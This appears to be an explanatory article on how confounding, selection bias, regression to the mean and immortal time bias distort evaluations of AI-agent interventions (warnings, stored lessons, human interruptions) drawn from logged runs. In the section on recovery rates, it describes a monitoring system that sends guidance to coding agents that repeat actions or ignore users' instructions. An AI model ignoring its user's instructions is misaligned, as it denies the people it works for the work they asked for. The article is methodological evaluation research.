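# Selection bias and confounding in evaluations of AI agents from logged runs

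## Why a helpful intervention can look harmful in the logs

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. It reads the current state of a task, chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a file, and repeats this with each result until it submits an answer or runs out of time. Developers and researchers use logs of these attempts to judge what makes agents succeed. They often want to judge interventions that happen partway through an attempt, such as a warning that the agent is going in circles, an instruction retrieved from a memory store, an automatic retry, or a person taking over. A helpful intervention can look harmful in the logs because warnings go to agents that seem to be in trouble, and people take over from agents that are failing. Attempts with an intervention may therefore succeed much less often than attempts without one because of the problems that prompted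 it.

Such comparisons are subject to both confounding and selection bias. Confounding occurs when something influences both whether an attempt receives the intervention and how the attempt ends. Selection bias occurs when the attempts, tasks or people analysed are not a fair sample of those the claim is about. Much of the vocabulary comes from medicine, where both problems have long been known. Doctors give drugs to people who are ill, so simply comparing patients who take a drug with patients who don't can make a useful drug look dangerous.

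### What a logged run contains

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, logged step by step from start to final outcome. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe each step as follows. The model receives a context holding all earlier messages and generates a response, which may include reasoning, text and tool calls. The environment then returns something, usually a tool's output. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the same process in causal terms. The agent is in a state, samples an action from the probabilities the model assigns to actions in that state, and receives a result. At the end, a scoring function converts the whole sequence into a number between 0 and 1, which in most of what follows is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

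The task setup is everything in place before the first step: the task, the starting environment, the model version, the prompt, the tools and the budget. An intervention is an addition or change to a run, where we want to know how that addition or change affects the outcome. The trigger is the rule, model, person or agent decision that determines when the intervention happens.

A log that records only whether a warning appeared groups together runs with different chances of success. A run without a warning may have ended before the trigger could fire, passed the trigger's check, or lost the message to a technical fault. Evaluators need to be able to distinguish these cases. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on security tasks, uses interventions that fire at a fixed turn or after a particular event, and it records separately whether a run reached that point and whether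 the intervention arrived.

### Why the same setup gives different outcomes

Bjarnason and his colleagues measured how much agents' results vary between runs with identical settings. They ran every combination of three models and two scaffolds (the software that passes messages to the model and carries out its tool calls) ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks in the benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified, at each of two sampling settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten passes with identical settings. The results still varied at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). Rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

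A single changed choice can decide the outcome of a run, because each token becomes context for the tokens after it and a small early difference grows. On a task from the web framework Django, two runs of the same model at temperature 0 produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the plan in one run became to search for a certain class, and in the other to check the source code. In the first run, the model then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

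Other sources of variation lie outside the model, such as ambiguous task wording, tool errors, slow responses and rate limits on outside services (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025). Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran 432 agent configurations five times each on scientific tasks. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, they found that about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeats of the same configuration.

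So a task setup has a fixed probability of success, but any single run can succeed or fail. If a warning had appeared only in the failing Django run, a reader of the two logs might well have blamed it. More runs solve this problem because chance differences average out, but they don't remove confounding. An estimate from a million logged runs would be more precise and still biased.

### The outcome the log leaves out

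An intervention caused a success if the run would have failed without it. Statisticians give each run two potential outcomes, Y(1) if it gets the intervention and Y(0) if it doesn't, and define the effect on that run as Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of these outcomes can be observed. Someone who takes a pill for a headache learns whether the headache stops, but not whether it would have stopped without the pill. *Identifying culture as cause*, a methods article that uses this example, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that dates from the statistician Paul Holland's 1986 work, and stresses that it is a problem of identification, not estimation. A larger sample does not reveal the missing outcome. An outcome from another run can stand in for it, but only if that run is a fair substitute.

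Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this framework to agents in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. Their intervention is a refresh, in which the software around the model queries the environment again because the agent may be acting on outdated information. An ordinary run either includes the refresh or doesn't, so the log records only one of the two outcomes. They call it a rescue when the refresh turns a failure into a success and a harm when it turns a success into a failure. The average effect is the rescue rate minus the harm rate. An average of +9 points could mean nine rescues and no harms in every hundred runs, or thirty rescues and twenty-one harms, and anyone deciding whether to deploy the refresh would want to know which.

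An agent's randomness slightly complicates the definition of the effect. Xiao and colleagues remove the randomness by having the model always choose its most likely token, so each continuation from a given point has a single result. *Causal Agent Replay* keeps the randomness and runs the agent forward many times from the same point. The effect is then the difference between two distributions of outcomes, or between two probabilities of success if the only outcomes are success and failure.

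### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An agent makes 1,000 runs, 800 on easy tasks and 200 on hard ones. A monitoring rule sends the agent a warning message when it detects signs of trouble. The message helps on both kinds of task, and for simplicity we assume it helps all runs on the same kind of task equally.

| Tasks | Runs | Success without the message | Success with the message | Runs in which it fires |
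|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 90% | 95% | 40 |
| Hard | 200 | 20% | 30% | 160 |

Of the 200 warned runs, 38 of the 40 easy ones succeed (95%) and 48 of the 160 hard ones succeed (30%), for a total of 86 successes (43%). Of the 800 unwarned runs, 684 of the 760 easy ones succeed (90%) and 8 of the 40 hard ones succeed (20%), for a total of 692 (86.5%). An analyst who compares only the overall rates finds that warned runs do worse by 43.5 percentage points.

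Without the message, 68 of the same 200 warned runs (36 easy and 32 hard) would have succeeded, or 34%. The message raised their success rate to 43%. The effect on triggered runs is the success rate of runs that got the intervention minus the rate those same runs would have had without it. Here it is +9 points, even though the raw gap is −43.5 points.

The two figures fit together exactly. Write the raw gap as the average of Y(1) among warned runs minus the average of Y(0) among unwarned runs, since those are the outcomes the log contains. Then subtract and add back the one quantity it lacks, the average of Y(0) among warned runs:

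raw gap = [average Y(1), warned − average Y(0), warned] + [average Y(0), warned − average Y(0), unwarned]

The first bracket is the effect on triggered runs. The second is the difference in baseline success, meaning how differently the two groups would have done if nobody had got the message. In the example it is 34 − 86.5 = −52.5, and so

−43.5 = 9 − 52.5.

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any intervention and any trigger. Treating the raw gap as the intervention's effect assumes that the last term, the baseline difference, is zero. Suppose the message fired in 200 runs picked at random, so that about 160 were easy and 40 hard. Warned runs would then succeed 82% of the time and unwarned runs 76%. The baseline difference would vanish, and the raw gap of 6 percentage points would be the true effect on those runs. The error can also make a useless message look helpful. If such a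 message went to 200 easy runs and no others, warned runs would succeed 90% of the time and the rest 72.5%.

A given intervention looks worse when the monitoring rule is better at picking out runs that are going to fail. The warned group then has a lower baseline success rate, which makes the raw gap more negative.

Within each kind of task, the results show the invented message's true benefit, with success rates of 95% against 90% on easy tasks and 30% against 20% on hard ones. The message looks harmful only when easy and hard tasks are pooled, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. Comparing runs within each difficulty level (stratification) or reweighting them gives the right answer here because difficulty is the only other difference between warned and unwarned runs, and the table records it. In real logs, the runs may differ in other ways, and those differences may not be recorded.

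### Common causes, reverse order and common effects

A baseline difference can arise in more than one way, and the remedies differ. A diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect helps identify the source of the difference. The effect being evaluated is always the arrow from the intervention to the outcome, and the bias comes from the other arrows.

In the worked example, task difficulty is a common cause, with one arrow to the warning, because hard tasks set off the monitoring rule, and another to the outcome, because agents fail hard tasks. Warnings and failures would tend to occur together even if no arrow joined them. The warning would then be a marker, an event associated with an outcome that it does not cause. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of cigarette lighters. People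 who carry one have more strokes because smokers carry lighters and smoking causes strokes.

The typical case is known in medicine as confounding by indication. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* defines it as the situation in which the reason for prescribing a drug, such as the severity of the disease, is itself associated with the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of COX-2 inhibitors, painkillers that doctors tend to give to patients who are already at risk of stomach bleeding. Those patients go on to bleed more, so the drug can appear to cause the bleeding. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, a review of 117 articles, found confounding by indication named in 38 of them, more than any other subtype of confounding. Similarly, if a monitoring rule triggers an intervention more often on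 difficult tasks, which an agent is more likely to fail anyway, the intervention can appear to cause the failures.

Reverse causation, in which a failure already under way triggers the intervention, is easy to confuse with a common cause such as task difficulty. For example, an agent deletes a file it needs, and the resulting error messages set off a warning. *Reverse causation bias* describes the medical version, in which doctors prescribe a drug for the first symptoms of a disease that nobody has yet diagnosed. Patients take proton pump inhibitors for stomach complaints that turn out to be early signs of colon cancer, so the drug is associated with the cancer. In a diagram with enough time steps, the deleted file is also a common cause, since it leads to both the warning and the failure, but it is harder to adjust for than task difficulty. Task difficulty is set before the run starts, so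 an analyst can adjust for it by comparing runs on the same task. The file is deleted during the run. Two runs with an identical setup can diverge at the 94th token, and if only one of them then makes a mistake and gets a warning, no fact about the setup will explain the difference.

The timing of treatment sometimes reveals this kind of confounding. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a Finnish study as a case of confounding by indication. In a preliminary analysis, men who took diuretics appeared to die of prostate cancer at 2.61 times the rate of men who did not. The ratio was highest, at 3.17, among men who had taken a low dose for a year or less before the end of follow-up. If diuretics had caused these deaths, the ratio should have risen with exposure. The clustering of prescriptions shortly before death fits better with doctors treating men who were already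 very ill.

Selection bias arises when the intervention and the outcome (or something that affects the outcome) have a common effect, and the analyst looks only at runs in which that effect occurred. In the invented example of 1,000 runs, suppose the team keeps a log only if the run got a warning or failed, since those are the runs worth reviewing. The archive then contains all 200 warned runs, with their success rate of 43%, but only the 108 unwarned runs that failed, with a success rate of zero. The gap is now +43 points. Even if the warning had no effect, the archive would show a success rate of 34% for warned runs and zero for unwarned ones. This association comes from discarding every unwarned success, not from difficulty or trouble.

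Archiving rules are seldom that crude, but scoring rules can have a similar effect. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, a run that doesn't submit an answer in time gets no score, and on one task, predicting how RNA molecules fold, only 61.7% of runs submitted one. Average scores therefore cover only the runs that finished. For the small and medium models, a longer time limit raised the share of runs that finished and lowered the average score. Selection is one possible reason, because extra time may let weak runs finish and lower the average without making any run worse. But the pattern largely held when the researchers compared only configurations that finished under every time limit, so selection may not explain all of it.

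Adjusting for a common cause removes bias, but analysts who add more variables can introduce selection bias if one of them is a common effect. The number of steps in a run is likely to be such a variable, because both a warning and an agent's difficulty with the task may lengthen the run.

### Regression to the mean

Comparing each run with itself before and after the intervention can also mislead, because triggers fire when things look unusually bad, and unusually bad moments tend to be followed by better ones. This is regression to the mean. When two measurements of the same thing are imperfectly correlated, an extreme value of one goes, on average, with a less extreme value of the other. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains it with exam marks. A very high midterm mark reflects ability plus some luck, and the student is unlikely to be as lucky on the final.

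Without any message, the invented agent fails 80 easy runs and 160 hard ones. If we rerun those 240 failures with nothing changed, and each new attempt has the usual chance of success for its kind of task, 72 easy runs and 32 hard ones succeed. That is 43% of a group whose success rate had been zero. Someone who added an encouraging sentence to the second attempt could easily credit the sentence for the improvement. Real agents also gain from repetition alone. Bjarnason and his colleagues estimated that one model solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% on at least one of five attempts, with no intervention between them.

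The best-known example is a health programme in Camden, New Jersey, in which nurses and social workers visited patients who had been hospitalised repeatedly. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. Admissions in the programme group fell by 38 percentage points between the six months before enrolment and the six months after, but they fell by about as much in the usual-care group. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme group and 61.7% of the control group had been readmitted. The confidence interval around the adjusted difference ran from a reduction of about 6 points to an increase of about 7.6, so the result is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm, but not with an effect anywhere near 38 points.

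Regression to the mean therefore biases the result in the opposite direction from the confounding in the worked example. When an intervention is triggered by signs that a run is going badly, the same logs can make it look harmful if the evaluator compares runs with and without it, and helpful if the evaluator compares runs before and after it.

### Three questions an evaluator may be asking

*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* tells researchers to state which causal quantity they want, and for which population, before they draw a diagram or calculate anything. When an intervention fires in only some runs, there are at least three candidates, and people confuse them.

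An evaluator may want to know whether the intervention helped in the runs where it fired. This effect on triggered runs, +9 in the invented example, matters to someone working on the content of the message.

The all-runs comparison measures whether having the intervention available helps the system overall. It compares the success rate over all runs with the intervention available, whether or not it fired, with the success rate over all runs without it. The invented agent succeeds in 778 of 1,000 runs with the message available and 760 of 1,000 without it. This difference of 1.8 points is the 9-point gain in the runs that saw the message, averaged over all runs, 80% of which never saw it. The calculation holds only if having the message available doesn't change those other runs, and an agent that knows help will come may behave differently from the start. A gain of 1.8 points is also hard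 to detect. Bjarnason and his colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine passes over the whole benchmark for each system, at the median amount of noise they measured.

The Camden trial led to a dispute of this kind. Finkelstein and colleagues compared everyone offered the programme with everyone who was not, and found no effect. Yang, Wiest and colleagues reanalysed the data by how much patients took part, in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (2023). Patients who took part more had lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days, and they argue, correctly, that a comparison of everyone offered the programme can miss such effects. But only the offer was randomised, so the reanalysis depends on assumptions about patients who engage that the original comparison did not need. Three of the paper's five authors worked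 for the organisation that ran the programme.

Finally, an evaluator may want to know whether the intervention would help if it fired more often. That depends on its effect in the runs where it does not fire now. In the invented example, these runs are mostly on easy tasks, and the message would raise their success by 5.25 points on average. Sending it in every run would raise the agent's overall success from 76% without the message to 82%. But suppose the message instead distracted agents on easy tasks, lowering success there from 90% to 85%. It would still raise success in triggered runs by 7 points, and the all-runs comparison would still favour the system with the message by 1.4 points, but sending it in every run would lower overall success to 74%.

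Xiao and colleagues similarly distinguish detecting trouble from predicting that a particular response will help. In their setting, a refresh fails to save some runs that have gone wrong and derails some that looked normal. A team considering a looser trigger for refreshes needs evidence about runs near the new threshold, which neither the +7 nor the +1.4 provides.

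## Raw comparisons of logged runs

The simplest way to judge an intervention from logs is to compare the average results of runs with and without it. Bob, an autonomous coding agent that blogs publicly under its own name, did this repeatedly in the spring of 2026 to evaluate its own stored instructions, which it calls lessons. Lessons are short notes on matters such as resolving conflicts between edits, and software inserts one into a run when certain keywords appear. A grader then scores the run, normally between 0 and 1. The posts are one agent's unreviewed account of its own logs, but they follow the same comparison over several weeks and describe what happened when Bob acted on the results.

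### Lessons that fire after an error

Bob (2026), in *Why Your Recovery Lessons Look Harmful*, analysed 308 runs. The library held 131 lessons, of which 69 had enough data. For each lesson, Bob subtracted the average grade of runs without it from the average grade of runs with it. Bob calls this leave-one-out analysis, although it didn't involve rerunning the agent with a lesson removed.

| Lesson | Example of a keyword | Difference in grade | p-value | Share of runs |
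|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving merge conflicts | "Automatic merge failed fix conflicts" | −0.203 | 0.019 | 9% |
| Branching from the main version | "PR contains unrelated commits" | −0.214 | 0.025 | 6% |
| Selecting files before saving a change | "pathspec did not match" | −0.153 | 0.015 | 9% |
| Format of commit messages | "commit message" | +0.237 | <0.001 | 40% |
| Workflow for autonomous runs | "autonomous session" | +0.159 | 0.008 | 43% |

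The keywords for the three negative lessons are error messages or descriptions of a mistake. For example, the lesson about merge conflicts triggers after version-control software reports that it can't combine two sets of edits. Bob concludes that problems trigger these lessons, rather than the lessons causing the problems. The keywords for the two positive lessons come up while the agent is planning or doing ordinary work.

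This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. By the identity for the raw gap, −0.203 is the sum of the lesson's effect and the difference in baseline grades. The log fits both an effect of +0.05 with a baseline difference of −0.253 and an effect of −0.05 with a baseline difference of −0.153. A lesson containing bad advice about merge conflicts would fire on the same error messages and also be associated with low grades.

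Chance is another possible explanation. The merge-conflict lesson appeared in about 28 runs and the branching lesson in about 18. If none of the 69 lessons were associated with the grade, three or four would still have p-values below 0.05 on average. Small p-values make chance less likely, but they don't distinguish a lesson's effect from confounding.

When a lesson enters the run also matters, and the posts differ on this. An earlier post, *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful*, describes software that selects lessons by matching keywords against a context that includes open pull requests (proposed code changes) and automated test results, then inserts them before the run starts. A problem already listed in that context is part of the task setup, so it is easier to adjust for than a conflict the agent creates halfway through.

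The positive lessons are equally suspect. The lesson on commit messages probably appears most often in runs that produced something to commit. In the first of these analyses, *Do Your Agent's Lessons Actually Help?*, the grade depended on what a run produced, including commits and pull requests, so the lesson could correlate with higher grades even if the agent ignored it.

One lesson's apparent benefit disappeared in a comparison of similar runs. The lesson, called progress-despite-blockers, tells the agent to find other productive work when its main tasks are blocked. In *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful*, it had the largest benefit of the lessons listed, at +0.305. About two weeks later, Bob (2026), in *Teaching an AI to Improve Its Own Instructions*, found an average grade of 0.453 in runs with the lesson and 0.342 in runs without it, but the difference was −0.021 between runs in the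 same category of work. Bob now thought the lesson had looked helpful because it fired more often in productive runs.

### From 23 harmful lessons to 2

By April, the raw comparison was flagging 23 lessons as significantly harmful. Bob (2026), in *23 Harmful Lessons. Actually 2*, added a function that checks each flagged lesson for signs of confounding, and it removed the flag from 21. Ten were "ghosts", lessons that remained in the historical data although their files no longer existed. Four were about choosing a workflow, and these fire at the start of complicated runs. Three appeared in more than 80% of runs, and the other four fired mostly in monitoring or debugging work, which tends to get low grades anyway.

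These are reasons to distrust a negative score, but they don't show that a lesson is harmless. A lesson that has already been removed no longer requires a decision about deletion, but it may have done damage while it was in use. A lesson that appears in nearly every run leaves few runs without it for comparison, so its effect is uncertain and could be large.

A high match rate (the share of runs in which a lesson appears) is also a poor test for confounding. If software inserted a lesson into a random half of all runs, the match rate would be 50% with no confounding. In March, Bob flagged any lesson with a match rate above 30% as likely to be confounded. That rule misses all three negative lessons in the table, which Bob considers confounded, and flags both positive ones, which the same post presents as helpful.

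The check left two lessons, one of which Bob had already archived. The other, browser-verification, is an instruction to check that changes to a web page actually appear. It scored −0.08, which Bob attributed to the difficulty of browser work. But the same lesson had scored +0.249 in the March post, *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful*, which treated this as a real benefit. Browser work was presumably no easier in March. The mix of tasks and the grading may both have changed between the two analyses. The average grade over all runs was 0.140 in the March post and 0.501 in *How Bob's Lessons Self-Correct* (Bob, 2026), which also reports that grades shifted noticeably after a change of grader.

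Checking only the negative lessons also skews the overall average. *Fixing the Lesson Saved the Lesson, But Broke the Dashboard* (Bob, 2026) reports an average difference of +0.002 across all lessons. Excluding 32 lessons labelled as confounded, all with negative scores, raised the average to +0.060 and changed the dashboard's verdict from "degraded" to "healthy".

Removing negative numbers from a list raises its average, whatever the reason for removing them. Suppose 20 lessons have no effect, but by chance ten score +0.1 and ten score −0.1, so the average is zero. Removing eight of the negative ones raises the average to about +0.067. On 20 April, after 2,058 runs, Bob counted 31 helpful lessons and no genuinely harmful ones, but acknowledged that lessons for recovering from errors were still hard to score fairly.

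Bob also switched all the lessons on or off for a fixed set of tasks, so that task difficulty could not affect which runs got them. *Do Behavioral Lessons Actually Help?* (Bob, 2026) found that a small model passed seven of eight tasks either way. A trial on nine tasks then gave nine passes with lessons and six without. Bob announced an improvement of 33%, but withdrew the claim the next day in *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate* (Bob, 2026), after two more trials showed no difference, with eight passes either way in one and seven either way in the other. These tests are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and they can't show which individual lessons help.

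### When biased scores choose the next intervention

Raw scores are more harmful when software acts on them automatically. *Thompson Sampling for Agent Session Management* explains how Bob's system chooses among the lessons that match a run. Thompson sampling draws a random number for each option from a probability distribution based on its past successes and failures, then picks the options with the highest draws. Here, each run's grade counts for or against every lesson the run included.

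Suppose a merge-conflict lesson raises the success rate in runs with conflicts from 20% to 30%. After 100 such runs, its record is 30 successes and 70 failures. A second lesson has no effect but is inserted mostly in routine runs, and has a record of 80 successes and 20 failures. If both lessons match a run with a conflict and there is room for only one, the selector will almost always insert the useless one. Success in those runs then falls back towards 20%. The merge-conflict lesson's record doesn't show this loss, because the record changes only when the selector inserts that lesson.

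Thompson sampling occasionally tries options with poor records, which is meant to correct its mistakes. In this example, more trials would only confirm that runs with the merge-conflict lesson succeed 30% of the time. That figure is accurate, but the selector needs to compare it with the 20% success rate of similar runs without the lesson, not the 80% success rate of routine runs.

Bob recognised this danger and suggested setting a minimum probability of inserting lessons triggered by errors. It is unclear whether the selector ever suppressed a useful lesson. Bob reported in *When Your Learning System Forgets to Learn* (2026) that the selector had gone 87 runs without learning anything.

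Bob's choice of scaffold is better evidence of the problem. *Confounded Experiments in Agent Evaluation* (Bob, 2026) describes a Thompson-sampling selector that sent most work to the scaffold Claude Code because its runs had an average grade of 0.615, against 0.553 for another scaffold, gptme. Claude Code's higher average came from the models it had been running, not from the scaffold. About 63% of its runs in Bob's table used Opus, the most capable tier, while about 77% of the gptme runs used budget models. Among runs on the middle tier, Sonnet, gptme scored 0.588 and Claude Code 0.555.

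The comparison within the Sonnet tier is fairer, but it doesn't establish that gptme is better, because the two scaffolds may have received different tasks. Bob also suspected that the grader was biased against gptme. Complaints that the work did not advance revenue goals appeared in 69% of low-graded gptme runs and 10% of high-graded Claude Code runs. But this compares one scaffold's low-graded runs with the other's high-graded runs, so an unbiased grader could produce a similar gap.

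The same thing can happen more slowly when scores guide the writing of new lessons. In *Which Lessons Actually Help AI Agents?*, Bob (2026) decided to favour lessons about process over those about particular tools because the process lessons had better scores. Bob later built a system in which a language model rewrites low-scoring lessons and Bob measures them again after 14 days. Regression to the mean will make some of those rewrites look successful even if they have no effect. The score of one lesson about strict time limits had already risen from −0.358 in one period to −0.111 in the next, which Bob described as an improvement.

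### Runs that end before the intervention

A raw comparison can also mislead because of when an intervention happens. Suppose an agent attempts the same task 100 times, and 60 runs succeed before step 30. At step 30, the software sends a message to the 40 runs still active. The message has no effect, and 10 of those runs succeed. The success rate is 25% for runs with the message and 100% for the rest. The message looks harmful because every run without it had already succeeded.

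A fair comparison includes only runs that were still active at step 30. Suppose the agent makes another 100 runs with the message switched off. Again 60 succeed before step 30, and 10 of the remaining 40 succeed later. Among runs still active at step 30, the success rate is 25% both with and without the message.

This removes the error due to timing, but not other confounding. If a monitor sends the useless message only to the active runs that are doing worst, the message will still look harmful.

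Epidemiologists call the timing error immortal time bias. *The hazard of using the Poisson model* describes immortal time as a period in which the outcome cannot occur because of how a study defines exposure. For example, if a study counts people as users of a drug once they fill a prescription, every user must have survived until then.

*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* discusses a study of 22,620 older patients who had been hospitalized with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers counted patients as users of inhaled steroids if they filled a prescription within 90 days of leaving hospital, and found that users had a 29% lower death rate. But a patient who died in the first week without filling a prescription counted as a non-user, so early deaths made the drug look better. In agent logs, the direction of the bias depends on how the early runs end. If the 60 early runs in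 the example had crashed instead of succeeding, the same useless message would seem to raise the success rate from 0% to 25%.

Comparing only runs still active at a chosen step corresponds to landmark analysis in medical research. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* explains that researchers choose a point in time, exclude patients who died or left the study before it, and define treatment from that point. Choosing the step is difficult in agent logs because few runs will have received the message by an early step, and few will still be active at a late one. The result also applies only to runs that last until the chosen step. If messages arrive at different steps, an analyst can instead compare each run that receives one with a run still active at the same step that hasn't received one yet.

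Ignoring the steps before the message isn't enough to remove the bias. According to *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, leaving immortal time out of the follow-up period doesn't fully remove the bias it causes. The treated group still contains only people who survived long enough to be treated.

### Recovery rates among triggered runs

Grouping runs by later events can bias an analysis even when every run had an intervention. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system at Meta that watches coding agents and sends guidance when it detects misbehaviour, such as repeating the same action or ignoring the user's instructions. A language model counted a run as recovered if the agent stopped the misbehaviour and then made progress. It counted 90.93% of 5,194 runs with exactly one intervention as recovered, and 79.07% of 5,360 runs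 with several.

The abstract reports the 90% figure, but a run that recovers after one intervention is less likely to need another, so recovery helps determine which runs are in the first group. The recovery rate over both groups is about 85%.

Even that figure doesn't show how many agents would have recovered without help. Nanda and colleagues found that some agents had already recovered by the time late guidance arrived. They ran a separate experiment in which a random subset of runs had detection but no guidance. The detector found misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks in that group and 15.14% in the group with guidance. These figures aren't recovery rates, but they suggest that guidance has a real and fairly modest benefit.

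### People who interrupt coding agents

Users decide when to interrupt an agent, so their interventions are especially hard to evaluate from logs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted a turn, meaning the agent's work between one user message and the next. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each step, so they may have been replacing approvals with interruptions. Anthropic adds that experienced users may have been attempting harder tasks.

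These rates measure how often people step in, but not whether it helps. The reasons people interrupt suggest that a raw comparison could be biased in either direction, because people interrupt both when the agent is in trouble and when the work has gone well enough for them to take over. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from people who had received enough help to continue alone, and 7% from people who wanted to take the next step themselves.

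Anthropic also reports that, among its own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A better agent would succeed more often and need less help, and the employees may also have changed how they used it, so these trends don't show that interventions had been holding the agent back.

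*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had chosen to share their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The paper also used a language model to rate each session's success from 0 to 100. These ratings can be compared between sessions with and without interruptions, but the comparison may be misleading.

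But the interruptions themselves cause some of the low ratings. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, one of the most common problems was that a user had ended the session before the agent could deliver anything useful. A developer who stops an agent from pursuing a bad plan may have saved an hour of work, but the session still gets a low rating. An evaluator can't judge whether the interruption helped without knowing whether the developer eventually finished the task and how long it took.

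Measures of output have similar problems. *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis by the software-analytics company Jellyfish, found that long turns with little human involvement produced about 11 times as many net lines of code as long turns with heavy involvement. The company says it doesn't know whether people were correcting agents that had gone wrong or whether the tasks needed less code. It also can't tell from its data whether a person was interrupting an agent or giving it more context.

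## Adjusting logged comparisons for task difficulty and agent

If a log records how the runs that got an intervention differed from those that didn't, an analyst can adjust for the differences by comparing only runs that are alike in those respects. Adjustment can reverse a result, and the direction of the result can depend on which factors the analyst holds fixed. Research on the length of agents' runs gives an example, although length is a feature of a run and not an intervention.

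### Are failed runs longer?

In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) counted the steps that three coding agents took on two versions of SWE-bench. Failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average than successful ones for every agent on both versions, and they suggested that stopping long runs early could save computation. In a newer dataset, from *ReCast* (2026), failed runs averaged 25.9 steps and successful ones 17.2, but neither this comparison nor the earlier one holds the task fixed.

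In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) checked whether failed runs are still longer than successful ones when the agent is held fixed. They collected 9,374 runs by 19 agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent attempted each task once, apart from some missing runs. All 19 agents had longer failed runs than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9% depending on the agent.

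The next comparison was between different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, so failed runs were 10% shorter. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%).

Comparing one agent's successful and failed runs does not control for task difficulty. All 19 agents took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents solved, so an agent's failures are concentrated on tasks where its runs are long anyway. Comparing different agents' runs on the same task holds difficulty fixed, but the successes come mostly from stronger agents, which may take more steps on every task.

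An invented example shows that these two influences alone can produce both results. Two agents each make 100 runs on an easy task and 100 on a hard one. Each agent's runs on a given task all have the same length.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 20 steps, 60% succeed | 40 steps, 10% succeed |
| Stronger agent | 30 steps, 90% succeed | 50 steps, 50% succeed |

For a given agent and task, run length is unrelated to success, but combining tasks or agents makes the two look related. When the tasks are combined, failed runs are longer on average than successful ones for both the weaker agent (33.8 steps versus 22.9) and the stronger agent (46.7 versus 37.1). When the agents are combined instead, successful runs are longer on both the easy task (26 steps versus 22) and the hard task (48.3 versus 43.6).

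This is closely related to Simpson's paradox in the earlier example of 1,000 runs, where dividing the runs by difficulty gave the right answer. Here, dividing them by agent gives one answer, dividing them by task gives the opposite answer, and dividing them by both gives zero. An analyst can't tell from the arithmetic which division to use. The choice depends on what influences both the behaviour and the outcome, and here both ability and difficulty do.

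Run length is also a problematic measure of task difficulty because it partly depends on the outcome. An agent can stop once it succeeds, while a failing agent may repeat itself until it reaches the step limit. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the length of a reference solution instead of the agent's own run. Success fell as tasks got longer in 45 of 48 combinations of model and task type. The paper notes that this doesn't show that length causes failure, since longer tasks may also require more searching or have stricter constraints.

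The average lengths also don't justify early stopping. Someone setting a limit of 60 steps needs to know how many runs still active at step 60 would later succeed.

### Repeated runs by one agent on one task

Comparing repeated runs holds the agent and the task fixed. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each SWE-bench Verified task, all with the same scaffold. They ranked each set of four runs from fewest tokens to most. Accuracy rose modestly from the lowest-token run to the next, then levelled off, although the highest-token run typically used about twice as many tokens as the lowest. Across tasks, higher token use went with lower accuracy. Tokens aren't the same as steps, but the difference between the within-task and across-task results suggests that much of the apparent penalty for long runs comes from task difficulty.

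*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) also compares runs of the same model on the same task, and makes a stronger claim. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models attempted each of 108 tasks three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. For each task, Lee identified the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. A run's score was the number of tools it shared with that set, divided by the number of distinct tools in the run and the set combined. Successful runs scored on average 0.060 higher than failed runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

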